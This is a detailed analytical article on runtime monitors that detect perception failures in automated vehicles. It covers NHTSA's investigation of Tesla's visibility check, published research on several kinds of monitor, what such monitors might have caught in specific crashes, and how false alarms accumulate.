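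A trained visibility check can make the same kind of mistake as an object detector. If its training images include plenty of fog but little dust lit by a low sun, it might give a dusty image a degradation score of 0.3, below a threshold of 0.5, and treat the image as normal. The object detector then receives that image and reports an empty road.

The two errors are likely to occur together because both programs use the same image. If the check fails on 10% of degraded images and the detector misses the vehicle ahead in 10%, independent errors would coincide in 1% of those images, but errors caused by the same images could coincide in up to 10%.

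Fog shows how an image can look usable when the important part is not. The contrast between an object and its background falls with distance, roughly as

C = C₀ · e^(−3d/V)

where C₀ is the contrast without fog, d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, lane markings 20 metres ahead keep 55% of their contrast, but a car 80 metres ahead keeps only 9%. The lower part of the image looks fairly normal, while the car has almost faded into a pale background. A check that averages quality over the whole image could pass it. Whether Tesla's check works this way is not public.

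### How early a visibility warning can come

A visibility warning can come earlier than an alarm about a particular object, which cannot sound until the object is within range of the sensors. The car can give the warning as soon as it can no longer stop within the range of its cameras. The highest safe speed is the one at which the stopping distance, v·t + v²/2a, equals the camera range. The table assumes, as before, braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.4 seconds for software or 1.5 seconds for a driver.

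| Distance at which an obstacle becomes visible | Highest safe speed, automatic braking | Highest safe speed, human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 36 mph | 25 mph |
| 50 m | 53 mph | 40 mph |
| 100 m | 78 mph | 63 mph |

In fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres, a car at 65 mph is going too fast even if nothing is ahead. The check could trigger then and slow the car gently, perhaps minutes before it reached a stopped vehicle. Glare may leave much less time, because it can appear suddenly when a car rounds a bend or comes over a hill.

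In its July letter, NHTSA asks how much time passes at each step, from when the obstruction first comes into view to when the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers before the system disengages. The answers could show whether the late alerts came from slow recognition or from a deliberate delay like the one in Uber's software.

Most drives through fog or low sun end safely, so early warnings would often be unnecessary and annoying. A driver who commutes towards the rising sun might get dozens of alerts a year without ever meeting a stopped car. Braking each time would be more annoying and could surprise the driver behind. The letter asks Tesla about every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking or slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real problems.

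Tesla also made the warning less prominent. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and any safety studies behind the decision. A milder alert makes frequent false alarms easier to tolerate, but a driver looking at the road can miss a silent message on a screen. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

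### What Tesla changed

Tesla began developing an update to the check on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. When the agency upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, since an earlier alert could still come too late. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* interprets it as a concession that the update would not have helped in most of the crashes. That goes slightly too far, because Tesla may have lacked the data to judge some of them, but Tesla's estimate gives no reason to expect a benefit in the other six. NHTSA's concern covers the check "both as originally deployed and later updated",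 so the agency does not think the update settled the matter.

Tesla has also tried to improve the images. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that a capability called "direct photon counting" eliminated the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw brightness readings. Cameras usually compress these into fewer levels. If a sensor records 4,096 levels and the finished image has 256, readings of 4,000 and 4,010 may look identical. Raw readings would preserve the difference, which could help the software find a car against a bright sky. But once a pixel reaches its maximum reading, any further detail is lost, so "eliminated" is a strong claim. The July letter requests the tests behind it and a list of the cars that have the capability.

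A year later, Tesla executives told investors that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles and made its visibility checks stricter. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that FSD would not be available if, for example, a build-up of residue obscured a camera's view. This rule is sensible for residue, which stays on the camera until someone cleans it and so can be detected before FSD is turned on. But the problem at Rimrock was sun glare, and a check at the start of a trip cannot rule out glare later in the drive.

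### Would radar have helped?

Fog, dust and sunlight interfere much less with radar than with cameras. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the check and to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) acknowledges this but infers that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title and NHTSA's interest, but it is not evidence of what Tesla knew. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He argued that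 no such radar existed at the time and that adding ordinary radar to cameras made the system less safe.

Radar would probably have helped most where the vehicle ahead was moving, because its speed distinguishes it from signs and bridges. The Toyota at Rimrock was stationary. Earlier Teslas with radar had hit stopped emergency vehicles in clear weather, so an ordinary radar might well have detected the Toyota and the software still not braked. Even so, a radar echo from the road ahead, combined with a camera image full of glare, would have been a good reason to slow down.

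### The warnings that worked

When the check works and the driver slows down, there is usually no crash and nothing for NHTSA to investigate. Suppose FSD drivers met dangerous glare or fog 900 times, and the check warned them in time on all but nine occasions, which ended in crashes. The check would have failed 1% of the time. If drivers had met such conditions only nine times, got no useful warning and crashed every time, it would have failed 100% of the time. NHTSA would have nine crashes to review in either case.

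The true figure could be anywhere in between. Many failures also leave no trace, because the road is empty or the driver slows down without a warning. The nine crashes therefore show that the check can fail in ordinary conditions, but not how often it fails or whether FSD handles glare worse than people do. Glare had already contributed to the first collision at Rimrock.

The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's 2024 request gave detection by the car and consumer complaints as examples of how to identify poor visibility. A search based on those two signs would miss a crash if the car had not detected the poor visibility and nobody had complained. The 2026 request added conditions that Tesla identified afterwards.

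The most useful evidence would be how often the check detected poor visibility, missed it or raised a false alarm on ordinary trips. The July letter asks for those counts on Tesla's test data, along with the miles driven on FSD each month. The test data could give a failure rate for the images Tesla chose, but that rate may not apply to the roads its customers use.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and false slowdowns (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still open in early December, and Tesla had not issued a recall over the check.

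The public may never learn the answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. A later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

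## How well monitors find missed and mislabelled objects in tests

Carmakers keep most of their logs confidential, so researchers mainly test monitors on public recordings of ordinary drives. Because people have labelled the vehicles and pedestrians in these recordings, researchers can check when a detector missed one and whether the monitor raised an alarm at that moment.

The detection rate is the share of frames with a missed object in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of frames without a miss in which it raises an alarm. Making a monitor more sensitive increases both rates, so many papers also report AUROC, which covers every possible sensitivity setting. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a random frame with a miss a higher alarm score than a random frame without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

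### Thresholds on confidence scores

The simplest monitor uses the confidence scores the detector already produces. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) flags any box that scores below a threshold as a possible unknown object. A higher threshold catches more unknown objects but also flags more ordinary ones. Like any check on scores, this method cannot flag an object the detector missed.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the detector's highest score in a frame is low. They ran CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed or mislabelled at least one road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 were errors. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. It flagged 98% of the error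 frames, but also 99% of the others. Yatbaz and colleagues say the likely reason is that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high score.

The highest score alone is a crude measure. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) instead trained a network to predict misses from the detector's confidence scores. On camera images from two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, the network's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.85, and it failed to flag between 17% and 42% of the error frames. The scores carry some information about misses, perhaps because crowded or dim scenes affect both. This can help a monitor recognise a difficult scene, but a plain road with one undetected truck may not look difficult.

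### Disagreement between copies of a model

An ensemble is several copies of a detector, each trained from a different random starting point. The monitor treats a result as uncertain when the copies disagree. Dropout sampling imitates this with a single network by running it several times, with random parts switched off each time.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained four copies of a lidar detector on KITTI and four on nuScenes. They measured uncertainty by how much the copies disagreed about a car's position and size and, separately, by how low the copies' average confidence was. In the comparisons they list, these measures separated correct detections from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.92.

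The researchers looked for strict thresholds that kept wrong detections to an average of 1% of accepted detections. When they applied these thresholds to a new condition, such as a greater distance, those that still met the limit rejected at least 71% of correct detections. Thresholds chosen specifically for the new condition did little better. A monitor that slowed the car for every rejected detection would slow it for most correctly detected cars.

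Some thresholds also stopped working when conditions changed. On KITTI, 76% of distant detections were wrong, compared with 34% of near ones. A threshold chosen in clear weather could let through too many wrong detections in rain even though the AUROC did not fall, so a good AUROC does not guarantee that a particular threshold still works. Taylor and colleagues conclude from two earlier studies of camera detectors that new conditions harm a detector mainly by making it miss objects, and that recalibration can correct its scores without stopping its accuracy from falling.

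These figures cover only objects that the ensemble reported. Patel and Jung built each detection from a box found by the first copy and required matching boxes from at least two others. If the first copy missed a car, the ensemble produced no detection and no measure of uncertainty, even when the other three found it. The final detections matched 86% of the labelled cars on KITTI but only 40% on nuScenes, though many of the unmatched nuScenes cars were probably distant or hidden.

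### Shared blind spots

A different ensemble could raise an alarm whenever any copy detects an object, which would help if the copies missed different objects. Suppose each of four copies misses 10% of trailers. If their errors were independent, all four would miss the same trailer once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose every copy misses the 2% of trailers that look unlike anything in the training images, and each independently misses about 8% of the rest. Each copy still misses about 10% overall, but all four now miss the same trailer in about 2% of cases, or 200 times as often. Adding a fifth copy trained on the same images would barely change this, because it would also miss nearly all of those trailers.

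Research outside driving describes the same weakness. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, notes that ensemble copies with highly correlated solutions show little uncertainty even when their shared answer is wrong. Neither ensembles nor dropout sampling compares the input with the training data. In simulations from *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026), choosing cases for review by disagreement alone found fewer errors than choosing the same number by how undecided the averaged prediction was. The simulated copies had no systematic shared errors, so disagreement could do worse in a real ensemble.

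### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another kind of monitor compares the detector's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images, and raises an alarm if they are far apart. In principle, this could catch a strange object that every copy of a detector misreads.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three such methods on 2,693 photographs of people from COCO, a general image collection. The task was to predict which photographs contained a person that the detector YOLOv8 had missed. The methods had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely above chance. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people overall, and at most 65.5% of those in the photographs that the methods accepted as safe.

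The results were poor because a detector often misses people in ordinary photographs, so an image's unfamiliarity is a weak predictor of failure. One method reached 0.689 on drawings, paintings and bad-weather images, which really were unusual. Yatbaz and colleagues tested a similar method on lidar data from nuScenes. Its AUROC was 0.617, and to catch 95% of the frames with errors it had to flag 87% of the frames without them.

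These methods also typically give one result for the whole image. An overturned truck 80 metres away fills a small part of an otherwise familiar motorway scene, so it may hardly change that result.

Score thresholds, ensembles and detectors of unfamiliar input can therefore all miss the same object. If the object detector treats a trailer as background, there is no score for a threshold to check. Copies of the detector trained on the same images are likely to make the same mistake, and the detector's internal response may look like its response to an empty road. According to Riedlinger and colleagues, the lack of a reliable estimate of collision risk along a car's whole path is a major safety and research gap.

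Detectors can also lose objects at other stages. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identified five ways a detector can lose an object, each involving a different component. The frequency of each differed significantly between benchmark images and images from robots, so a monitor tuned to benchmark misses may face a different mix of misses on the road.

### Networks trained to predict misses

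Researchers can also train a second network on examples of the detector's failures, instead of looking for unfamiliar input. Yatbaz and colleagues built such a monitor for CenterPoint. It summarises the detector's internal activity in each frame and looks for patterns across four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 when it used only one frame.

The table shows the false-alarm rate at several detection rates. The last column converts this rate to false alarms per hour of driving, based on the two labelled frames per second in nuScenes.

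| Error frames detected | Other frames flagged | Frames falsely flagged per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | About 1,500 |
| 80% | 50% | About 3,100 |
| 90% | 64% | About 3,900 |
| 95% | 76% | About 4,600 |

Neighbouring flagged frames would often belong to the same alarm, so a driver would experience fewer separate alarms than flagged frames. But a monitor that catches half of the error frames and falsely flags another frame every two or three seconds is too unreliable to control the brakes. At that setting, only 27% of its alarms would be correct. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend it as an extra signal that needs little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

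The monitor did nearly as well at predicting errors 1.5 seconds ahead, with an AUROC of 0.687 for a slightly different version. But it may be recognising errors already under way rather than giving useful early warning, because an object that the detector misses now is often still missed 1.5 seconds later.

Keser and Knoll trained a similar monitor for camera detectors, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.91. On KITTI, it beat the network trained on confidence scores by 0.06 and 0.11 for the two detectors they tried. On the larger and more varied BDD100K, the gains were less than 0.02. For one detector on BDD100K, the monitor flagged all but 3% of the error frames, but roughly 31% of its alarms were false, judging by the paper's other figures. Keser and Knoll attribute some of the false alarms on KITTI to objects missing from the human labels. This only partly excuses those alarms, because in their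 two examples the detector had found the unlabelled objects, so there was no miss to report.

The strongest result comes from a monitor that uses a separately trained model. Zimmermann and colleagues compared YOLOv8's internal response with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. Their monitor learned to treat a mismatch between the two as a warning, and reached an AUROC of 0.929. It rejects photographs that probably contain a person YOLOv8 missed, but does not locate that person. At a setting meant to give 5% false alarms, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the accepted photographs, up from 64.3%.

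DINO's different training may help because it gives the monitor information that YOLOv8 lacks. However, COCO consists of everyday photographs, not driving video. The improvement in rain, snow and fog was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean up to 1,800 falsely flagged images an hour. The monitor also needs a second large network, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this would add.

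### Rules about how objects behave

A consistency check doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote rules to detect output that must be wrong, each in fewer than 60 lines of code. They checked 50 randomly chosen alarms from each rule by hand.

| Rule raises an alarm when | Alarms caused by a real detector error |
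|---|---|
| A vehicle disappears and soon reappears | 96% |
| A vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Camera and lidar detections do not match | 98% |

The researchers also tested whether the rules could find errors made at high confidence. They ran the first three rules on video from a street camera, took the ten highest-confidence errors each rule found, and ranked their scores among those of all the detector's boxes. Some of these errors ranked as high as the 94th percentile, meaning that only about 6% of boxes had higher scores. A monitor looking for low scores would have missed such errors. When the detector briefly lost a car, there was no score to rank, so the researchers used the average score from the frames around the gap.

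This is good evidence that rules can catch errors that a confidence monitor cannot. But the researchers did not count the errors that the rules missed, so the detection rate is unknown. A high percentile also does not show how close to 1 the scores were, because it only ranks them. Kang and colleagues also describe a rule for labels that change rapidly, which was the problem at Tempe. They measured similar rules on television news and heart recordings, but not on driving data. Every alarm they checked in those tests was correct.

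A rule that raises an alarm when an object disappears works only if the detector has found the object at least once, because otherwise the tracker has no record of it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses an automated vehicle's approach to a stopped car. The tracker drops the car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and another five misses lead to a crash. A rule could raise an alarm during the first nine misses, while the tracker still has a record of the car.

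### Comparing cameras, radar and lidar

A sensor cross-check can catch an object that one detector misses if another finds it. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tested this in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their 18 tests compared the outputs of the camera, radar, lidar and combined system. A test failed if two outputs differed in the number of obstacles, in an obstacle's label or in its position by more than 2.5 metres. The scenarios included an overturned truck and a stopped car revealed when the vehicle ahead changed lanes.

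Most of the monitors built on these tests detected more than 80% of the faults, and more than 90% of their alarms were correct. The simplest monitor, which raised an alarm whenever any test failed, was right 89% of the time. A more elaborate probabilistic monitor was right only 77% of the time because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm, but it was better at identifying which component had failed.

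In another scenario, a deer crossed the road and the camera software missed it. The radar detected the deer, and the mismatch triggered an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 19 mph and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs in varied light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. But the alarm stopped for a while as the car approached, because the deer had left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar software both missed the deer, which left no mismatch to trigger the alarm.

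In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in real recordings. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which, if either, detected each of 187,544 labelled objects.

| Distance | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 71% | 10% | 14% | 5% |
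| 10–30 m | 46% | 11% | 23% | 20% |
| 30–50 m | 30% | 8% | 27% | 35% |
| Over 50 m | 19% | 4% | 19% | 58% |
| All | 38% | 9% | 22% | 31% |

A cross-check could catch a missed object only if one of the sensors found it. If the two detectors' misses were independent, both would miss about 13% of objects between 10 and 30 metres away. The real figure was 20%, probably because small or partly hidden objects are hard for both. At highway speeds a car needs to detect obstacles more than 50 metres away, where neither detector found most of the objects.

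These figures make detection look worse than it would be in the car's own lane, because they cover all directions, include hidden objects and count a badly placed box as a miss. The detectors disagreed about 31% of the objects, or nearly ten per frame, so a simple cross-check would raise alarms too often to be usable unless it ignored most disagreements.

A disagreement between sensors also does not show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and comparing each sensor's output with that prediction. If the camera's output differs from the prediction much more than the radar's does, the camera is more likely to be the source of the error.

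### Checking whether the road is occupied

Class-free obstacle detection determines only whether something occupies the space ahead. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* that this is enough to avoid a collision. If obstacles occupy the regions O₁ to Oₙ, a path is safe when it stays outside their union, O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ Oₙ. Changing a label from "vehicle" to "pedestrian" does not change the union. Labels still help predict movement and plan a smooth journey.

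Their method separates lidar points on the ground from points above it, using geometry instead of a trained network. Engineers can therefore work out in advance what it will detect. In a simplified version, the method detects every obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the lidar. Suppose a is 0.005 and b is 5 centimetres. The method would then detect an obstacle 25 centimetres high from 40 metres away. With a 0.4-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car could stop in that distance from 47 mph, which becomes its speed limit on roads where such obstacles may appear. Nobody can derive a comparable limit for a large neural network.

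*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a working monitor of this kind. It runs on low-cost hardware separate from the main driving system and checks raw lidar scans for anything in the car's planned path. It can trigger braking once an object has occupied the emergency zone for a set number of scans, or at once if the object is close and blocks enough of the path. In trials with a stationary obstacle at the edge of the path, the monitor detected the obstacle and prevented a collision every time. It did worse with two simpler emergency-zone shapes, detecting the obstacle too late with one and often missing it with the other.

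This approach uses no training images, so it avoids the blind spots they cause. It still has the sensor's blind spots, and a car without lidar would need another way to measure the shape of the road ahead. Trials with a solid obstacle also cannot show how often steam, spray or a low branch would stop the car. False alarms matter more for a monitor that can order an emergency stop.

### How the tests differ from the crashes

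Most of these tests are too short to measure false alarms at the rates that matter to drivers. The nuScenes test set contains 150 drives of 20 seconds, or 50 minutes in total. A monitor with no false alarms in that time could still average up to 3.6 an hour, at 95% confidence. Patel and Jung also had too little data. To choose a threshold that reliably keeps wrong detections to 1%, they would have needed about 300 independent recordings for each condition. They had 68 from nuScenes, of which at most 12 were in rain.

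The tests also count an alarm as correct whenever the detector has missed an object, whether or not the car was going to hit it. In the test by Yatbaz and colleagues, 15% of the frames contained a miss. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would flag about 1,100 frames an hour on ordinary drives, far too many for the car to brake each time.

Two projects try to identify which misses are dangerous. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compares the risk in the scene the car perceives with the risk in a corrected version. In 100 simulated scenarios with artificial faults, its method raised an alarm in 22 of the 24 that ended in a collision and in five of the other 76. The first alarm came an average of 4.72 seconds before the collision. These figures are excellent, but the researchers gave the method a nearly correct version of the scene, and working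 out what the car has missed is the hardest part on the road.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) identifies where an unseen object would change the car's plan and runs another detector on those parts of the image. In examples from two driving datasets, this found a parked car and a vehicle ahead that the original detector had missed. In another example, it removed a badly drawn bounding box that would have made the car brake hard unnecessarily. Concentrating on the planned path should reduce false alarms, although the second detector may miss the same objects as the first.

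Researchers often create faults artificially because real ones are scarce. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that few public datasets label sensor problems other than bad weather, and offers 94 routines for adding faults to camera, lidar and radar data. Researchers can control when an artificial fault starts and how severe it is, but they can create only faults that someone has thought of.

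The missed objects probably differ too. In datasets, many are small, distant or partly hidden, whereas the cars in the crashes hit trailers, fire trucks and other large vehicles that were often in clear view for several seconds. A monitor that has learned to recognise crowded, difficult scenes could do well in these tests and still raise no alarm on an open road with a single truck across it.

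## What a monitor would plausibly have caught in each crash

Researchers often cite these crashes as reasons to build runtime monitors. Antonante and colleagues begin their paper with the Tempe crash and argue that reliable monitoring would give a car enough notice to switch to a fail-safe mode or hand control to a person. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the Uber, Tesla and Cruise crashes. Its remedies include detecting unfamiliar input and falling back to conservative behavior.

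The crash records only partly show what a monitor would have caught. The ratings in the table are judgments of whether each kind of monitor would have raised a useful alarm in time. "Likely" means the record shows a usable signal before the deadline, and "possible" means it shows a signal whose timing or strength is uncertain. "Unlikely" means the monitor probably had no signal to detect in time. "Cannot be known" means the deciding data are missing. The braking deadlines assume a deceleration of 7 m/s² after a 0.4-second delay, and the Tempe deadline also allows for the slow build-up of Uber's braking.

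| Crash | Type of error | Signal on record | Alarm deadline | Confidence monitor | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Missed detection | None | 2.8 s before impact | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Culver City, 2018 | Late detection | Vehicle ahead slows, then leaves the lane at 3 to 4 s | 1.3 s | Unlikely | Likely, as a rule to hold speed |
| Tempe, 2018 | Wrong labels and predicted paths | Label switches repeatedly from 3.8 s | 2.5 s | Cannot be known | Likely |
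| Delray Beach, 2019 | Intermittent detection | Camera detects truck inconsistently and never matches radar | 2.6 s | Possible | Possible |
| Montgomery County, 2021 | Late detection | First detection at 2.5 s or 37 yards | 2.4 s | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
| Fontana, 2021 | Not established | Braking before impact, according to Tesla | Speed not published | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
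| San Francisco, 2023 (dragging) | Wrong position for the person struck | Lost track, legs in camera view, anti-lock braking | 1.8 s after impact, when the car moved off | Possible, with a different fallback | Likely, with a different fallback |
| Rimrock, 2023 | Not published | None published | Speed not published | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Late detection | Car ahead probably swerves; low confidence at 0.4 s | 2.7 s | Unlikely | Possible |

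### Crashes without an early warning in the perception data

At Williston, a confidence monitor would have had no reported object to evaluate. A monitor with access to discarded boxes could have done better only if the camera software had produced a box for the trailer, and nobody knows whether it did. A consistency check would also have had little to work with, because the software never tracked the truck and, as far as the log shows, neither sensor's final output included it.

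Crossing vehicles are also hard to detect early. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) quotes an industry research project that tested automatic braking against a target crossing the car's path. The system usually recognised the target "very late or not at all prior to impact", partly because the target was in view only briefly. A monitor that needs a first detection before it can raise an alarm would be at least as late.

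In Culver City and Philadelphia, the first recorded detections came about half a second before impact, well past the deadline. The earlier clue in both crashes was a vehicle ahead moving out of the way. In Culver City, a rule against accelerating into newly revealed space would have helped without any estimate of uncertainty, because the car was travelling at only 21 mph when the lane opened. Such a rule keeps the car from relying on road that its sensors have only just begun to cover, though strictly speaking it doesn't check perception.

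Holding speed would have achieved little in Philadelphia, where the car was already travelling at about 72 mph. A useful rule would have had to slow the car whenever a vehicle ahead changed lanes abruptly. Drivers change lanes abruptly for many reasons besides avoiding a stopped car, so this rule would have caused many more needless slowdowns than the one for Culver City.

Even on the more favourable reading of the log, the first detection in the Texas crash came only a tenth of a second before the deadline. A monitor could have raised an earlier alarm only if the detector's scores had fluctuated before the software reported anything, as scores did under flashing lights in the experiments by Feldman and colleagues. Nobody has published the car's scores. For the Fontana crash, the time of the first detection is missing.

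The car at Rimrock had a runtime check for poor visibility. NHTSA has not published what that check recorded, so we cannot tell whether a better one would have warned the driver in time.

### Crashes with an early warning

The case for a consistency check is strongest in the Tempe crash. The rapid label changes began 1.3 seconds before the deadline, and counting them would not have required knowing which label was right. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* argues that tracking algorithms can detect misclassifications but cannot assess how frequent or severe they are. A monitor could do that, for example by counting the label changes within the last two seconds. We can't tell whether a confidence monitor would also have raised an alarm, because Uber never published the confidence scores.

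At Delray Beach, a monitor could have used the camera's intermittent detections or their mismatch with the radar. Under the sensor-agreement rule, that mismatch was a reason for the car not to brake. The timing of these signals has not been published, and at most 1.4 seconds passed between the truck starting to cross and the deadline. A detection in the first half-second would have left time for an alarm, but one a second later would have left almost none. A confidence monitor might also have had a usable signal if the truck's scores were close to the threshold.

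In San Francisco, the software's track of a person suddenly ended at almost the same moment that it registered a collision. Detecting this conflict would have been easier than choosing the response. An alarm would have helped only if it had kept the car where it was. The survey's recommendation of a "conservative fallback" therefore needs more detail, since Cruise regarded pulling over as the cautious choice.

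### What safety engineers say would have helped

The argument in *Fast or Accurate?* for slowing down at Tempe relied on the road being otherwise empty. On a busy road, slowing down could cause a rear-end collision. The article concedes that the crash "will certainly not generalize" to all accidents involving automated vehicles.

Detecting unfamiliar input, as the survey suggests, would have addressed a smaller part of the problem. Uber's software had already labelled Herzberg "other", meaning unknown, more than a second before the deadline, but it had no cautious response to that label. A separate detector might not have reacted to her at all, since such detectors were poor at predicting when people in photographs would be missed.

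Volvo's simulation suggests that leaving the car's own emergency braking on could have helped, even with no monitor of Uber's software. But the simulation assumed that the sensors were perfect and, according to NTSB, that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. The results also seem optimistic because the simulated car slowed by more than the system's stated maximum. In the three runs that still ended in a collision, it slowed from about 43 mph to less than 10, a drop of at least 33 mph. NTSB gives that maximum as 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, and does not explain the discrepancy.

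The San Francisco analyses disagree more sharply about the first impact. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent attributed it to the Nissan launching the woman into the Cruise car's path. Koopman argues the Cruise car had several ways to avoid it.

Both accounts can be right about the facts, because they differ on how much a driverless car should anticipate. Koopman's standard is better for road safety, but a confidence monitor would not be enough to meet it. The car would need a rule for responding to a likely collision between other road users.

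They disagree less about the dragging. Waiting for remote confirmation, as Koopman proposes, would have prevented it. For that, the car would only have needed to detect that it had probably hit a person.

### The problem of hindsight

The most serious objection to these judgements is that they all come from searching for a signal after a crash, and the same signals also occur on many trips that end safely. The system may relabel a pedestrian several times as she waits at the kerb, or a camera may briefly detect a truck that the radar never confirms. A rule chosen because it would have caught one crash can therefore look excellent if no one counts its false alarms.

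At Delray Beach, security officers told NTSB that about 100 large commercial vehicles entered or left the farm each day, and NTSB counted seven crashes at the junction from 2010 to 2014. If traffic was similar in those years, large vehicles passed through the entrance about 180,000 times, or 26,000 times for each crash. Some of the crashes may not have involved a truck, and often no car would have been close enough for an alarm. Even so, trucks routinely pulled out there, and a check that treated each one as an emergency would nearly always have been wrong.

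*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, separates the quantities involved. In simplified form, the rate of crashes from a particular misperception is

P(crash) = P(S) × P(M | S) × P(C | S, M)

Suppose a fleet encounters pedestrians crossing at night a million times. The label for the pedestrian becomes unstable in 50,000 of these encounters (5%), and one of those ends in a crash. An alarm triggered by unstable labels would correctly flag a perception error 50,000 times but prevent at most one crash.

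A crash investigation shows that S, M and C happened together, but it cannot show how often M happens without C, which determines how often the monitor would give a false alarm.

Despite this objection, the crash evidence can still help rule monitors out, which hindsight does much more reliably than recommending them. If the signal a monitor relies on did not exist before the deadline, as seems to have been the case at Williston, no setting could have produced a timely alarm. To recommend a monitor, engineers also need to run the proposed rule on ordinary drives. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* notes that a formally written rule lets them search recorded perception data for violations. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so the company was well placed to count unstable pedestrian labels there, but it has not published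 such a count.

### How false alarms add up

A hypothetical check that is right 99.999% of the time when there is no hazard would still fire wrongly once in 100,000 decisions. At ten decisions a second, that is a false alarm every 10,000 seconds, or about every 2.8 hours of driving. A driver who used the system for an hour a day would get one roughly every three days.

Whether this false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how often the check catches a real problem. If it prevents one crash every 10,000 hours, it gives 3,600 false alarms for each crash prevented. To bring that down to one, it could give no more than one false alarm in 360 million decisions.

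The usual remedy is persistence, which means acting only when the check fires several times in a row. If errors were independent, two in a row would occur once in 10 billion decisions, or about every 32 years of continuous driving. Real errors tend to last, because a shadow that fools the software in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose instead that a false alarm starts every 2.8 hours and, at each decision, has an 80% chance of continuing to the next. If the car requires k alarms in a row, the average time between false alarms becomes

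2.8 hours / 0.8^(k−1)

and the car waits an extra (k − 1)/10 seconds before acting. The table shows the tradeoff at 65 mph.

| Alarms required in a row | Time between false alarms | Extra wait | Distance covered while waiting | Signal must start before impact by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 hours | None | None | 2.5 s |
| 5 | 7 hours | 0.4 s | 12 m | 2.9 s |
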